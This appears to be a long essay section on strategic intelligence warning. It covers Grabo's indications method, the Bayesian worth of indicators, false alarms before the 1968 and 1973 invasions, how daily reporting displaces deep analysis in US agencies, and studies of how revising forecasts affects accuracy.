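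By mid-July analysts had split into two groups. One thought the Soviet Union would not invade, because doing so would damage its international standing and its improving relations with the United States. This group tended to read each new deployment as more pressure on Dubček. The other group thought Soviet leaders would do whatever it took to keep Czechoslovakia, and read the same deployments as preparations for an invasion.

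Analysts could not easily tell from the troops on the border whether an invasion was coming, because a bluff also requires visible troops. The supply effort was better evidence. Grabo saw no reason for such a large and disruptive effort except an actual invasion, and the analysts who expected one found it the most convincing sign.

Around 1 August US intelligence judged that Soviet forces were in a high state of readiness to invade Czechoslovakia. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders then reached a shaky political agreement. American assessments began to put less stress on the danger, although the supply build-up was continuing and the troops had not left. The Soviet Union and its allies invaded on the night of 20 August.

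Grabo concludes that the agencies had enough evidence to call an invasion a grave danger, if not a probable one, but put off the judgment in the hope of more specific evidence. She wrote this knowing that the invasion had happened, and an analyst who thought the Soviets were bluffing could have pointed out that their leaders were still negotiating in August. Even so, the agencies' relaxation in early August is hard to defend, because the Soviet ability to invade was still growing.

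### How much one indicator is worth

The troops and the supplies in 1968 differed in *diagnostic value*, which is how much more often an indicator appears when the feared outcome is coming than when it is not. Analysts can quantify it with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tense situations like the one in 1968, 5%, or 50, end in an attack. An analyst sees a call-up of reservists in 80% of the 50 situations that end in an attack and in 10% of the 950 that do not. That gives 40 call-ups before attacks and 95 false alarms, so the probability of an attack after a call-up is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

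A second indicator with the same rates, and no other connection to the first, would raise the probability to about 77%. But suppose the second indicator is the army taking civilian trucks. Mobilisation plans usually require extra transport, so the army tends to take trucks after a call-up whether or not an attack is coming. If it does so in 95% of the call-ups that precede an attack and 90% of the others, the second indicator barely raises the probability.

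| What the analyst has seen | Situations that lead to an attack | Situations that do not | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Call-up of reservists | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Call-up and an unconnected second indicator | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Call-up and the trucks that usually follow it | 38 | 85.5 | 31% |

An analyst who only counts indicators would score the last two rows the same. Repeated reports cause a similar error. During crises, Grabo saw situation reports that repeated data the analysts had received 48 hours earlier. Anyone who counted these reports as new evidence would have counted the same event twice.

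An indicator can be useful even if it precedes few attacks. If it appears before 20% of attacks but in only 0.5% of other situations, seeing it raises a 5% probability of attack to about 68%. This is why Grabo asks how rare an indicator is.

The same arithmetic applies when collectors see no call-up. If they would reliably notice one, not seeing it lowers the probability of an attack from 5% to about 1%. If they would notice only half of all call-ups, the probability falls to about 3%. Poor coverage therefore makes not seeing a call-up less reassuring, but it doesn't change how much a sighting raises the probability of an attack, provided that collectors are equally likely to miss a call-up whether or not an attack is coming.

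These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because major attacks are rare. Modest errors also matter. If call-ups occurred in 20% of the peaceful situations instead of 10%, the first answer would fall from 30% to 17%. Grabo thought almost any procedure that made analysts examine each item separately would help, even without a formula. With rough numbers, though, colleagues can see exactly where they disagree more easily than with words.

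### False alarms and the Yom Kippur War

In the worked example, an indicator that seems reliable produces more than two false alarms for every true one, because attacks are rare. Officials who respond to every alarm pay for preparations they don't end up needing, and may start to ignore the alarms. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer, told the Dutch about nearly every planned date, including the real one, 10 May 1940. By then the Dutch had heard so many warnings that they did not alert their forces.

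Even correct warnings can lose their effect. In October 1969 American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question it, although they still believed it themselves. The offensive came in mid-February 1970.

Analysts know about this danger, and the CIA lists fear of crying wolf among the reasons they hold back in what they write, along with fear of being wrong, breaking with colleagues or annoying superiors.

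Israel's failure to foresee the war of October 1973 involved both false alarms and a poorly chosen list. Israel's leaders expected unmistakable signs of an attack 48 hours in advance, enough time to call up the reservists the country relied on. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts that Israeli intelligence also worked from an informal checklist known as "the Concept". According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt.

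The checklist had a reasonable basis in Egyptian doctrine, which followed Soviet doctrine in calling for a war to begin with a bombing campaign against the enemy's air force. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields and judged that its air force would not be ready before the winter. But Egypt expected Israeli air defences to destroy too many of its aircraft, so it had changed its plan and decided to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. It no longer needed to take the steps Zeira was watching for.

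Egypt also made its troop movements look ordinary. From the late 1960s its army held an exercise near the canal every year, and Israeli analysts learned to expect the build-up. The exercises raised the rate of false alarms, which made a build-up less useful as a warning sign. If troops mass in every year with a war and in 80% of peaceful years, seeing them raises the probability of war from 5% to only about 6%.

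Israeli analysts therefore had good reason to treat a build-up alone as weak evidence, but they wrongly assumed that the 1973 build-up was like the earlier ones. About a week before the war, Egypt called up reservists from four divisions for the exercise, then announced that it was releasing 20,000 of them, which seemed to confirm that the build-up was only an exercise. Israel had also raised its readiness that spring for an attack that never came. This strengthened the position of Zeira, who had thought an attack unlikely. Senior officers recognised the danger on 5 October, when more infantry and ammunition were already moving towards the canal. Israel began a partial call-up the next morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

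Grabo's five questions might not have helped the Israelis foresee the attack. They knew that Egypt wanted its lost territory back and had little hope of recovering it by diplomacy, but they thought Egypt was too weak to win and that attacking was too risky for it. They were largely right about the military balance, though they wrongly believed that Egyptian forces could not cross the canal. They also misunderstood what President Sadat needed from the war. Grabo argues that Sadat expected an attack to bring political gains even if it failed militarily.

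Her main remedy for repeated alarms is to judge whether an attack is coming separately from when it will come. She cites a study of 162 operations with planned start dates, of which about 44% began late and 5% early. A warning that names a date will therefore often look false within days. If the warning says instead that an army has prepared to attack and could do so at any time over the coming months, it remains accurate while the army stays in place. Officials may find this kind of warning less useful because it does not tell them when to act.

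### Whether better warning can prevent surprise

The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is usually ambiguous before an attack, and in the best-known cases the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who received the intelligence. Betts also thought each reform brought its own problems. If analysts always assume the worst, for example, they raise so many alarms that leaders ignore them. If an agency appoints a permanent critic to challenge its views, colleagues may come to treat the criticism as a ritual. He expected reforms to reduce failures only slightly.

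Grabo accepted that no warning could be certain, but she thought agencies had wasted much of the warning available to them. In her view, they could keep better files, hear minority views, and stop waiting for proof. She also noted that technical collection had improved and that the dispute over unidentified units was milder by 1968 than it had been in 1950. In an anecdote in her introduction, analysts who used the indications method forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention.

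That record is less clear than the anecdote suggests, because the committee misjudged China in October 1950. No one can calculate how often the method worked, either. Grabo notes that successful warnings may go unnoticed, because an attack that does not happen attracts no attention. Her cases show that particular errors were avoidable, but without a count of correct warnings and false alarms, they do not show how far better procedures would reduce surprise overall. Betts's argument leaves the same question open, since some failures may be inevitable even if agencies can make them much less common.

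Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gives some support to both of them. Copple reports that American and British intelligence warned their governments three months ahead. The agencies followed troop movements towards the border and, days before the attack, the arrival of field hospitals. France and Germany were still caught off guard because they did not believe President Putin was serious.

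Copple mainly criticizes the hope for unambiguous warning, meaning signs that nobody could mistake. At one planning session, she watched American officers argue for more than 90 minutes about what would count as such a sign, without agreeing. She thinks military plans should not depend on one, and that commanders should prepare in response to an opponent's posture and readiness, even while his intentions remain uncertain.

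This would lead to more false alarms, so it makes most sense for cheap preparations. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of damage in an attack. It is worth taking once the probability of an attack passes 10%, well below the 30% in the worked example. A full mobilisation that costs 5 units and prevents the same damage would need a probability above 50%. Planners can therefore take cheap precautions on weak warnings and keep expensive ones for stronger evidence.

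Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes rating each case of warning on three separate scales, rather than calling it a success or a failure as arguments about warning tend to do. The scales measure how accurately and promptly analysts understood the threat, how well their warning reached the right people, and how receptive decision-makers were to it. She applies them to British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the EU's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Performance often differed sharply across the three scales, and doing well on one sometimes hurt performance on another.

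Ikani chose these cases to illustrate the scheme, so they do not show which weakness is most common. The scheme does help identify what went wrong in a particular case. In November 1950 the analysis was late but substantially right, nobody knows how widely the warning circulated, and the commander did not act on it. Better indicators would have done little about the commander's inaction.

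## Current reporting and deep assessment compete for the same analysts

Keeping a chronology, testing assumptions and rereading old files take time, and the analysts who could do this work usually also have to write daily reports. A daily report has a fixed deadline and a senior reader who may ask about it the next morning, while a research paper can nearly always wait another week. So when an office is short-staffed, its manager tends to postpone the research, even if everyone there agrees that it matters more in the long run.

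Former officials and official inquiries have described this competition in the US intelligence agencies many times. They largely agree that research tends to lose to current reporting, but they disagree about the remedy, particularly whether a separate staff should handle warning.

### How daily work displaces research

The President's Daily Brief is a set of short intelligence articles for the President and a few senior officials. The WMD Commission's *Analysis* (2005), a chapter from the official inquiry into US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, describes how the Brief takes up analysts' time. Agencies often reward analysts for the number of pieces they write, and one analyst told the commission that an office with nothing in the Brief has nothing to show for its work. When an article interests policymakers, they ask questions, and analysts write more on the same subject to answer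 them. Long technical papers rarely fit the format, and briefers without technical training find them hard to discuss. Analysts may well conclude that their superiors value such papers less.

Analysts also have little time to read each document. A 1994 CIA study found that they spent an average of two hours a day scanning 200 to 300 documents, or 24 to 36 seconds on each, just to find reports worth writing about. The commission extrapolated that by 2005 an analyst who also had to connect names, telephone numbers and events across documents would need a full working day to keep up.

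Analysts who have no time to re-examine an assumption can keep repeating conclusions that depend on it. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Doug MacEachin, who later ran the CIA's analytic directorate, reviewed their papers and found that they had rarely examined this assumption and had not recognised how heavily their conclusion depended on it (Davis 2002, *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*). Davis also cites a 1999 report in which the CIA's Inspector General identified pressure for speed, brevity and decisive judgments as an obstacle to more careful methods.

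A stream of small updates can also hide a large change. Suppose an estimate puts the chance of a crisis at 10%, and each of the next twelve monthly notes raises it by three percentage points, to 46% by the end. No single note looks important. If the office reopens an estimate only when one month's news moves the figure by ten points, it won't reopen this one. Somebody has to compare the latest note with the original estimate as well as last month's note.

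Frequent reporting can also mislead in the other direction. The commission worried that a "drumbeat" of incremental news items affects a reader differently from one longer article that explains how the reports are related. The reader may take one event for several, like an analyst who counts repeated situation reports. One senior intelligence officer told the commission that policymakers were sometimes surprised to find a different view in the longer papers.

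### Testimony from Iraq and the National Intelligence Council

In early 2003 the Director of Central Intelligence asked Richard Kerr, a former deputy director, to assess the agencies' intelligence before the Iraq war. Kerr and three other former officials wrote three reports. The CIA's journal later published the unclassified one, from July 2004, as *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005). The report concluded that the agencies had moved away from long-term, in-depth analysis towards short products that directly supported policy. They wrote a great deal about Iraq but never combined the pieces into an account of how the country worked. Their judgments about weapons relied heavily on old information and untested assumptions.

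According to the group, the speed and volume of the work helped conceal these weaknesses. Quick answers to policymakers "gave the appearance of both knowledge and confidence". Analysts added more and more caveats because they had so little direct intelligence, but nobody reviewed the underlying case in response.

The group drew on the agencies' pre-war papers, interviews, and its members' experience managing analysis. The members knew the work well, but they had made their careers in the system they thought had declined. They also compared the agencies with a Cold War period that had failures of its own, including the 1962 estimate on Cuba.

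According to their review, the same agencies forecast the reactions of Iraq's ethnic and tribal groups largely correctly, with little hard information. The reviewers credited this to regional expertise that analysts had built up over years. This suggests that deep knowledge helps, but Iraq's weapons work was harder to assess because Iraq took trouble to hide it. The accurate forecasts also had little or no effect on policy. More time might not have corrected the weapons judgments. The reviewers thought that even if analysts had been more inclined to examine their assumptions, they would probably have kept views they had held so firmly for so long.

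The WMD Commission reached a similar conclusion about daily work the following year. In one example, which the commission called unusually dramatic, an Iraq analyst faced so much demand for current pieces that he gave up long-term research and then stopped reading his daily in-box of intelligence reports. A junior analyst with no expertise on Iraqi weapons picked out reports that might interest him. The commission's notes cite a November 2004 interview with former CIA analysts as the source. The commission put the supporting statistics in its classified report, so outsiders cannot tell how common such cases were.

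The commission also found that some analysts had failed to correct papers they had published, and that colleagues and policymakers then relied on the faulty versions. It proposed an electronic system that would flag any report the agencies had withdrawn or come to doubt, along with every paper that cited it. Legal databases had offered similar tracking for decades. With such a system, analysts would not need to remember which old papers depended on a discredited source, though they would still have to draw their own conclusions.

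According to the commission, the number of analysts fell by more than a third between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, so research would probably have shrunk even if demand for daily reports had stayed the same. Davis (2003), who had worked for or with the CIA since 1956, thought staff cuts had reduced in-depth work much more than current support, though he offered this as an impression, without figures. If he was right, managers protected the daily product when they had to choose.

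The best public figures come from Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which writes the national estimates. In 2016 the council, with a total staff of about 150, produced about 700 papers, and more than half were memos to the National Security Adviser or other senior White House security staff. After a 2004 law reorganised the intelligence agencies, the council had taken over current intelligence support for the White House committees where senior officials prepare decisions. Treverton (2018) writes in *Seeking for Strategy* that this greatly increased the "tyranny of the tactical".

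Treverton gives no count for any year before the change, and the number of memos does not measure the hours spent on them. Some memos dealt with forward-looking questions, such as how President Putin would respond to a particular American action. Treverton still thought all of them took time from more strategic work.

When Kerr's group returned to the subject in *A Holistic Vision for the Analytic Unit* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2006), some of the people it interviewed said that analysts did more research than most people believed. The group still concluded that current intelligence and policy support made up most of analysts' work. Some managers called their analysts "action junkies" who could answer separate questions but lacked the knowledge to put the answers in context.

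### The case for current reporting

Research cannot warn policymakers if they do not read it. In October 1990 the NIC forecast the break-up of Yugoslavia with what Treverton calls stunning prescience, but the estimate had almost no effect on American policy. For a related reason, William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the Board of National Estimates, which Sherman Kent had once led, in 1973. He thought it had developed an "ivory-tower mentality". Colby acknowledged that the White House was partly responsible, since President Nixon and Henry Kissinger had kept the Board out of some of their most sensitive dealings.

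Defenders of current reporting argue that daily contact prevents this kind of isolation. An analyst who answers questions every week learns which decisions are coming and when. Treverton says the council's chairs came to see its officers, who could speak in meetings, as more important than its estimates. A former analyst turned policy official told Davis that policymakers delay decisions for many reasons, but never because they lack a well-timed intelligence paper.

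Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, another September 2002 paper in the same series, reviews six outside and internal critiques of the agencies. Most called for more in-depth work, but a 1996 task force of the Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether government analysts were the right people to do it. The task force saw no general advantage for them over academics and private experts on familiar subjects and broad trends. Their advantage was in secret information, which is often most useful for the immediate problems that policymakers have to concentrate on.

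Daily work can also help analysts notice change early. Davis argues that analysts who read each day's reports can build a detailed understanding of how a country's politics works, if they keep asking why things happen and don't just summarise them. An analyst who has spent six months away on a research project may know the history better but miss what changed last week.

Finally, officials are more likely to act on a warning from someone whose work they already trust. This is probably the strongest argument for current reporting, because acting on a warning often means spending money or political capital before there is proof. But familiarity can create too much trust. Kerr's group thought daily briefings on Iraq probably made the conclusions sound more certain than the facts justified, because speakers left out the caveats included in written papers. Compulsory reports can instead reduce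 trust. Davis describes a senior policymaker who was indignant at warnings that analysts seemed to write only to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

### Who should be responsible for warning

Agencies can assign warning to a separate staff to protect it from daily work, or make every analyst responsible for it to keep it close to events. The case for specialists dates from the Cold War, when *Monitoring of War Indicators* argued that neither ordinary current reporting nor the estimate process could provide adequate early warning of war. The Watch Committee and its staff put that view into practice until 1975.

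At the end of the 1970s the agencies created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) quotes a 1979 directive that made strategic warning a task for intelligence but excluded tactical warning. Strategic warning then meant notice before an attack, and tactical warning meant notice that one had begun. Mary McCarthy, who held the post in the mid-1990s, later wrote an article titled "The Mission to Warn: Disaster Looms". James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the post in 2011.

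Supporters of a separate staff doubt that busy offices will find time for deep assessment. In 1998 a commission on missile threats, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, asked for a dedicated group of analysts because each new crisis pushed long-term work aside. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, in their 2019 book *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, reject the idea that every analyst can be a warning analyst. According to a review in The Cipher Brief, they think ordinary analysts are not capable of warning analysis and their managers are unwilling to support it. They would give the job to a small unit of senior analysts and exempt it from the usual requirement to agree its text with other offices.

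Skipping that process would save time and stop a majority from weakening an unwelcome warning, but it would also remove a check on the unit's mistakes. The reviewer complains that Gentry and Gordon do not discuss groupthink or the risk that the unit would select evidence to suit its case. The WMD Commission similarly expected offices that exist only to dissent to lose credibility over time and develop biases of their own.

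CIA doctrine took the opposite position, that "every analyst is a warning analyst". Davis doubted this, remarking that it was probably true if judged by intent rather than effect. Even so, he wanted ordinary analytic offices to do most of the strategic warning work, because their analysts have the subject knowledge, databases and contacts with policymakers. By strategic warning he meant notice of changes in a threat that should make officials reconsider how well prepared they are. He gave the National Intelligence Officer for Warning a supporting role, including writing independent warnings and providing a temporary base for analysts who needed to escape the pressures of their home office.

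Davis admitted that current work could displace deeper work in such offices, either because managers ordered it or because career incentives favored it. He wanted more analysts and better incentives, and told leaders to make clear that neither kind of work should displace the other. The instruction alone seems unlikely to work, because a manager can agree with it and still have a deadline the next day.

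The WMD Commission took a position between these two, recommending a long-term research unit inside the NIC, away from daily demands. At least half its analysts would come from other offices, usually for two years, so that they would arrive knowing current events and return with deeper knowledge. The NIC set up a Long-Range Analysis Unit, which became its Strategic Futures Group. Treverton credits the group with most of the work on *Global Trends*, the council's public study of the coming decades. But the rest of the council still faced the flood of memos in 2016, so protecting one unit evidently did not reduce the demand on everyone else.

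Kerr's group wanted each country or regional office to write current reports, research and estimates, with managers requiring research papers even if nobody published them. The group opposed moving more experts into single-issue centres and crisis teams, because regional offices seldom got them back. It also recommended another look at a CIA quarterly from the 1980s that tracked political instability with specific indicators. A specialist methods unit produced the quarterly, while country analysts judged the prospects for each government. This made the unit responsible for regular checks but left the subject with the analysts who knew it best. The group says that policymakers used the quarterly to spot trends and collectors to decide what to look for, but gives no figures for its accuracy.

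A change of staffing would not by itself make policymakers act on warnings. Davis thought the public record showed that officials had received and believed warnings of a major al-Qaeda attack before 11 September 2001, but had not taken protective measures to match. He therefore wanted policymakers to help choose warning topics and indicators, so that they would have a stake in the result. His model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials take part in assessments. He conceded that he might be romanticising the committee, and its record before the Falklands invasion supports that caution.

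The argument continued after Clapper abolished the post. *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018) includes a chapter on rebuilding strategic warning, and Proctor (2024) still listed the "every analyst" question among the field's key debates.

Experience has not shown which model works better. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised the agencies while they had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, and the agencies gave three months' warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine when they no longer had one. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show whether the post helped. The testimony doesn't settle the question either, because most of it comes from people explaining a failure, and analysts who have just been wrong have a reason to blame their workload. A fair comparison would need both kinds of staff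 to cover the same questions over the same period, with someone counting their correct warnings and false alarms. When Davis wrote in 2002, neither the CIA's analytic directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings.

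## Tests of whether frequent revision improves judgments

Since 2002 researchers have scored thousands of forecasts against what happened, and some recorded how often each forecaster revised. People who revised often were usually more accurate. They also tended to be better informed and more willing to work, so an office might not improve its judgments simply by revising them more often.

In a clean test, researchers would randomly assign half of the forecasters to revise every week and the other half every three months, then compare the two groups' scores. The main studies did not do this, but some still offer useful evidence.

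### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten. For example, they gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later judged whether each event had happened.

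About 94% of the analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The analysts were also fairly well *calibrated*, meaning that events they rated at 75%, for example, happened about 75% of the time. Their average calibration error was 12.7 percentage points, mostly because they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes then moved the forecasts further from 50%, changing 7.5 out of ten to 9, for instance, and the error fell to 4.6 points. The correction needed only a record of past errors, with no new evidence about the Middle East. However, Mandel and Barnes had fitted it to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advised other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

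The study compared each forecast with its outcome and did not follow later changes to the forecast, so it did not measure revision. Forecasts for six months to about a year ahead distinguished events from non-events about as well as forecasts for the next six months. This is some evidence that, on these subjects at least, a careful judgment did not become noticeably less reliable within a year.

The main results leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their wording was too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. They also leave out the 16% of the original forecasts that had no numbers. When Mandel and Barnes added either group back with rough values, the overall score worsened only slightly. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found them well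 calibrated but too cautious.

### How often good forecasters revise

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with university degrees and asked them questions such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date. The volunteers could change an answer at any time until the question closed.

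The organisers used the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. In the tournament's version, a perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 participants and 199 questions from the first two years. The number of forecasts a person made per question correlated with accuracy at 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.30 for working in a team and 0.23 for the best of the intelligence tests. Participants rarely revised, making an average of 1.58 forecasts per question, although questions stayed open for an average of 109 days.

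Mellers and colleagues analyzed each person's first and last forecasts on a question separately to see where frequent revisers' advantage came from. The link between revising and accuracy disappeared for first forecasts and grew stronger for last ones. If frequent revisers had just been more talented, their first forecasts should have been better too, so their advantage seems to have come from what they did afterwards.

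This does not fully separate the effect of revising from the traits of people who revise often. Someone who follows the news closely will probably revise more often and forecast better, but entering a new number every week would do little for a person who isn't interested. Frequent revisers may also have made their last forecasts later, when the answer was clearer.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast alone, using 481 questions from all four years. They randomly divided each person's questions in two, measured revising habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times with new divisions. They did this so that luck on one set of questions could not by itself create a link between revising habits and accuracy.

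They estimated that a person with average habits and no training would score 0.36. The score would be 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. The size of the changes mattered about as much, with an estimated score of 0.33 for someone whose typical change was 10 percentage points and 0.39 for someone whose typical change was 31 points.

Forecasters who made small changes were more accurate mainly because they had started with better forecasts and had less to correct. Those who revised often started no more accurate than others but ended up much more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes by 30% made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by about 0.3%. A manager who told analysts to make only small changes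 would therefore probably make them slightly less accurate.

Forecasters who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse than others. This suggests that a "reviewed, no change" note is weak evidence of a good review. The researchers could not see how carefully anyone had checked, so the result does not show that checking a forecast and leaving it unchanged is harmful.

The organisers did assign some conditions at random, including teamwork and a training course of about an hour on base rates, combining sources, and updating. Trained forecasters were 8% to 10% more accurate than untrained ones. Their revisions were 12% smaller on average and about 15% more frequent, although the difference in frequency could be due to chance. In a statistical breakdown, smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the training's benefit and more frequent revision for 17%, though the margin of error on the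 second figure included zero. Both shares are also uncertain because the course taught several skills at once, any of which could have affected both revising habits and accuracy.

Some of the benefit of revising may also have come from lowering probabilities as deadlines approached. In 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the event did not happen, so forecasters could improve their accuracy this way without learning anything new. The link between frequent revision and accuracy was nearly as strong on the remaining questions, but only 165 people had answered enough of them, so that result is less certain.

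The benefit seems to shrink as people revise more. The tournament's best performers, known as superforecasters, made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question once they worked in teams. Among them, the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and could have been due to chance.

The paper also warns that its findings may not apply where evidence arrives in a few large jumps, as in drug trials. This matters for AI because one test of a new model can overturn a judgment in a day. A large, immediate revision may then be right, even though large revisions were a bad sign in the tournament.

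### Intelligence reports against a daily market

US intelligence agencies run an internal prediction market in which staff use points to buy and sell shares in possible events. A share's price is the market's estimate of the event's probability, and it can change with each trade. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared this market with 41 intelligence reports that were published between October 2012 and May 2014 and had contributions from several agencies each.

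The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied for 99 events. The researchers compared these estimates with the market's probabilities on the same day. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points from the outcome, and those estimated from the reports were about 42.

The market had newer information, because its forecasts began between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But Stastny and Lehner found that the market's advantage was 17 points when the delay was 10 to 35 days, and about 2 points when it was more than 50. If age explained the gap, the advantage should have been biggest over the oldest reports.

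The researchers also asked the readers what each report implied given current events. This reduced the reports' average error from 41.6 points to 39.4, closing about a fifth of the gap with the market. By this measure, most of the reports' disadvantage was not due to their age, although the readers may have known less about recent events than the market's many participants.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, questioned whether the figures represented the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts before estimating what the reports implied, and the two sets of numbers were strongly correlated. Their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. This suggests that some of the reports' apparent error came from the difficulty of turning prose into numbers.

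Besides its daily updates, the market differed from the reports in that its users chose their own questions, received clear feedback and decided when to revise. The comparison also tested little long-term updating, because the researchers mostly used market prices from soon after a question opened. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, then varying one feature at a time.

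A smaller result suggests that a report can stay useful after its forecast is out of date. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecasts away from the report's conclusion, and in 32 of these their forecasts became more accurate. These readers seem to have learned from the report's explanation of causes while rejecting its forecast. Thirty-seven cases are too few for a firm finding, but they justify further investigation.

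### The CIA's Bayesian trials

The CIA experimented with regularly revising numerical estimates decades before the tournament. It used Bayes' theorem and divided the work between analysts and a computer. CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* gives the example of troops moving to a border. If the analyst judges that the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the computer doubles the odds of war. Odds of 1 to 9, a 10% probability, would become 2 to 9, or about 18%.

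The analyst therefore judged each piece of evidence separately and left the overall conclusion to the calculation. The psychologist Ward Edwards argued in 1968 that people usually revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, and the method was supposed to correct this tendency.

Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes one trial. The question in August 1969 was whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's young nuclear programme within the next month. Fisk compared the Bayesian method with the conventional one, in which analysts weigh the evidence as a whole and state a probability themselves.

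The Soviet Union did not attack, so the method that gave an attack a lower probability did better in this case. This is a weak test because a method that always produced low probabilities would also have done well, yet it would have failed badly before a real attack.

A later trial applied the method to the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* presented the method partly as a way to cope with the growing amount of information analysts received. At regular intervals, participants submitted new evidence and a coordinator combined it into one list. Each analyst rated how likely every item would be under each hypothesis, and the calculation produced new probabilities for circulation. The calculated probabilities moved away from 50% faster and further than the analysts' own overall judgments. This is an improvement only if the movement is in the right direction, and too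 few wars occurred in one region over a short period to check this.

The method did not become standard practice after the trials, probably in part because it took so much work. With ten analysts, twenty items and three hypotheses, each round would require 600 ratings. Analysts also had to decide whether two reports described the same event, how quickly to discount old evidence, and how to record that nothing had happened. An analyst who disliked the result could adjust the ratings until it changed. Clearly better warnings would have made these problems easier to tolerate, but the trials were too small to show that the method produced them.

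### A test for revising too much

An office that re-estimates every week may start reacting to noise. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a test for this, which compares how far a forecast has moved with how much its uncertainty has fallen.

Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p can be measured as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80%, and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a consistent forecaster, the expected total movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

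A consistent forecaster cannot expect to revise in a particular direction. Someone who expects to raise a forecast from 50% to 60% next week should already have raised it. So if today's probability is p and tomorrow's is q, the average of q must be p. The average squared revision, (q − p)², therefore equals the average fall in uncertainty from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), because both equal the average of q² minus p².

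Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and tomorrow's news is equally likely to move the forecast to 80% or 20%. The movement is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. If the forecaster eventually becomes certain of the correct answer, the total expected movement is 0.25, however many steps it takes.

| Forecast over time | Total squared movement | Fall in uncertainty |
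|---|---|---|
| 50%, 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 80%, 100% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 80%, 0% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 80%, 40%, 80%, 40%, 100% | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 70%, 50%, 70%, 50% | 0.16 | 0 |

The forecast that swings between 80% and 40% moves nearly four times as much as it should on average. The forecast in the last row moves repeatedly but ends where it began, so its revisions removed no uncertainty.

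A single question cannot prove that a forecaster revises too much. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% will be right four times in five, with movement of 0.13 (second row), and wrong one time in five, with movement of 0.73 (third row). The average is 0.25, as expected for a well-calibrated forecaster. An office therefore needs numerical forecasts on many questions so that it can add up the movement across them.

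The test also does not measure accuracy. Someone who answers 50% to every question and never revises gives useless estimates but still passes, because their movement and their fall in uncertainty are both zero.

When Atanasov and colleagues applied the test to their tournament data, they found that the average forecaster's estimates moved too much. The excess was 0.074 per question for forecasters who made large changes and 0.006 for those who made small ones. It was 0.024 for forecasters who revised often and 0.044 for those who revised rarely, so frequent revision did not cause the excess movement in this tournament.

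This result can be consistent with the simulation, in which slightly larger changes would have helped, because the simulation scored only the last forecast, while the movement test covers every change along the way. A forecaster can change their estimate too much from week to week and still finish too far from the answer.

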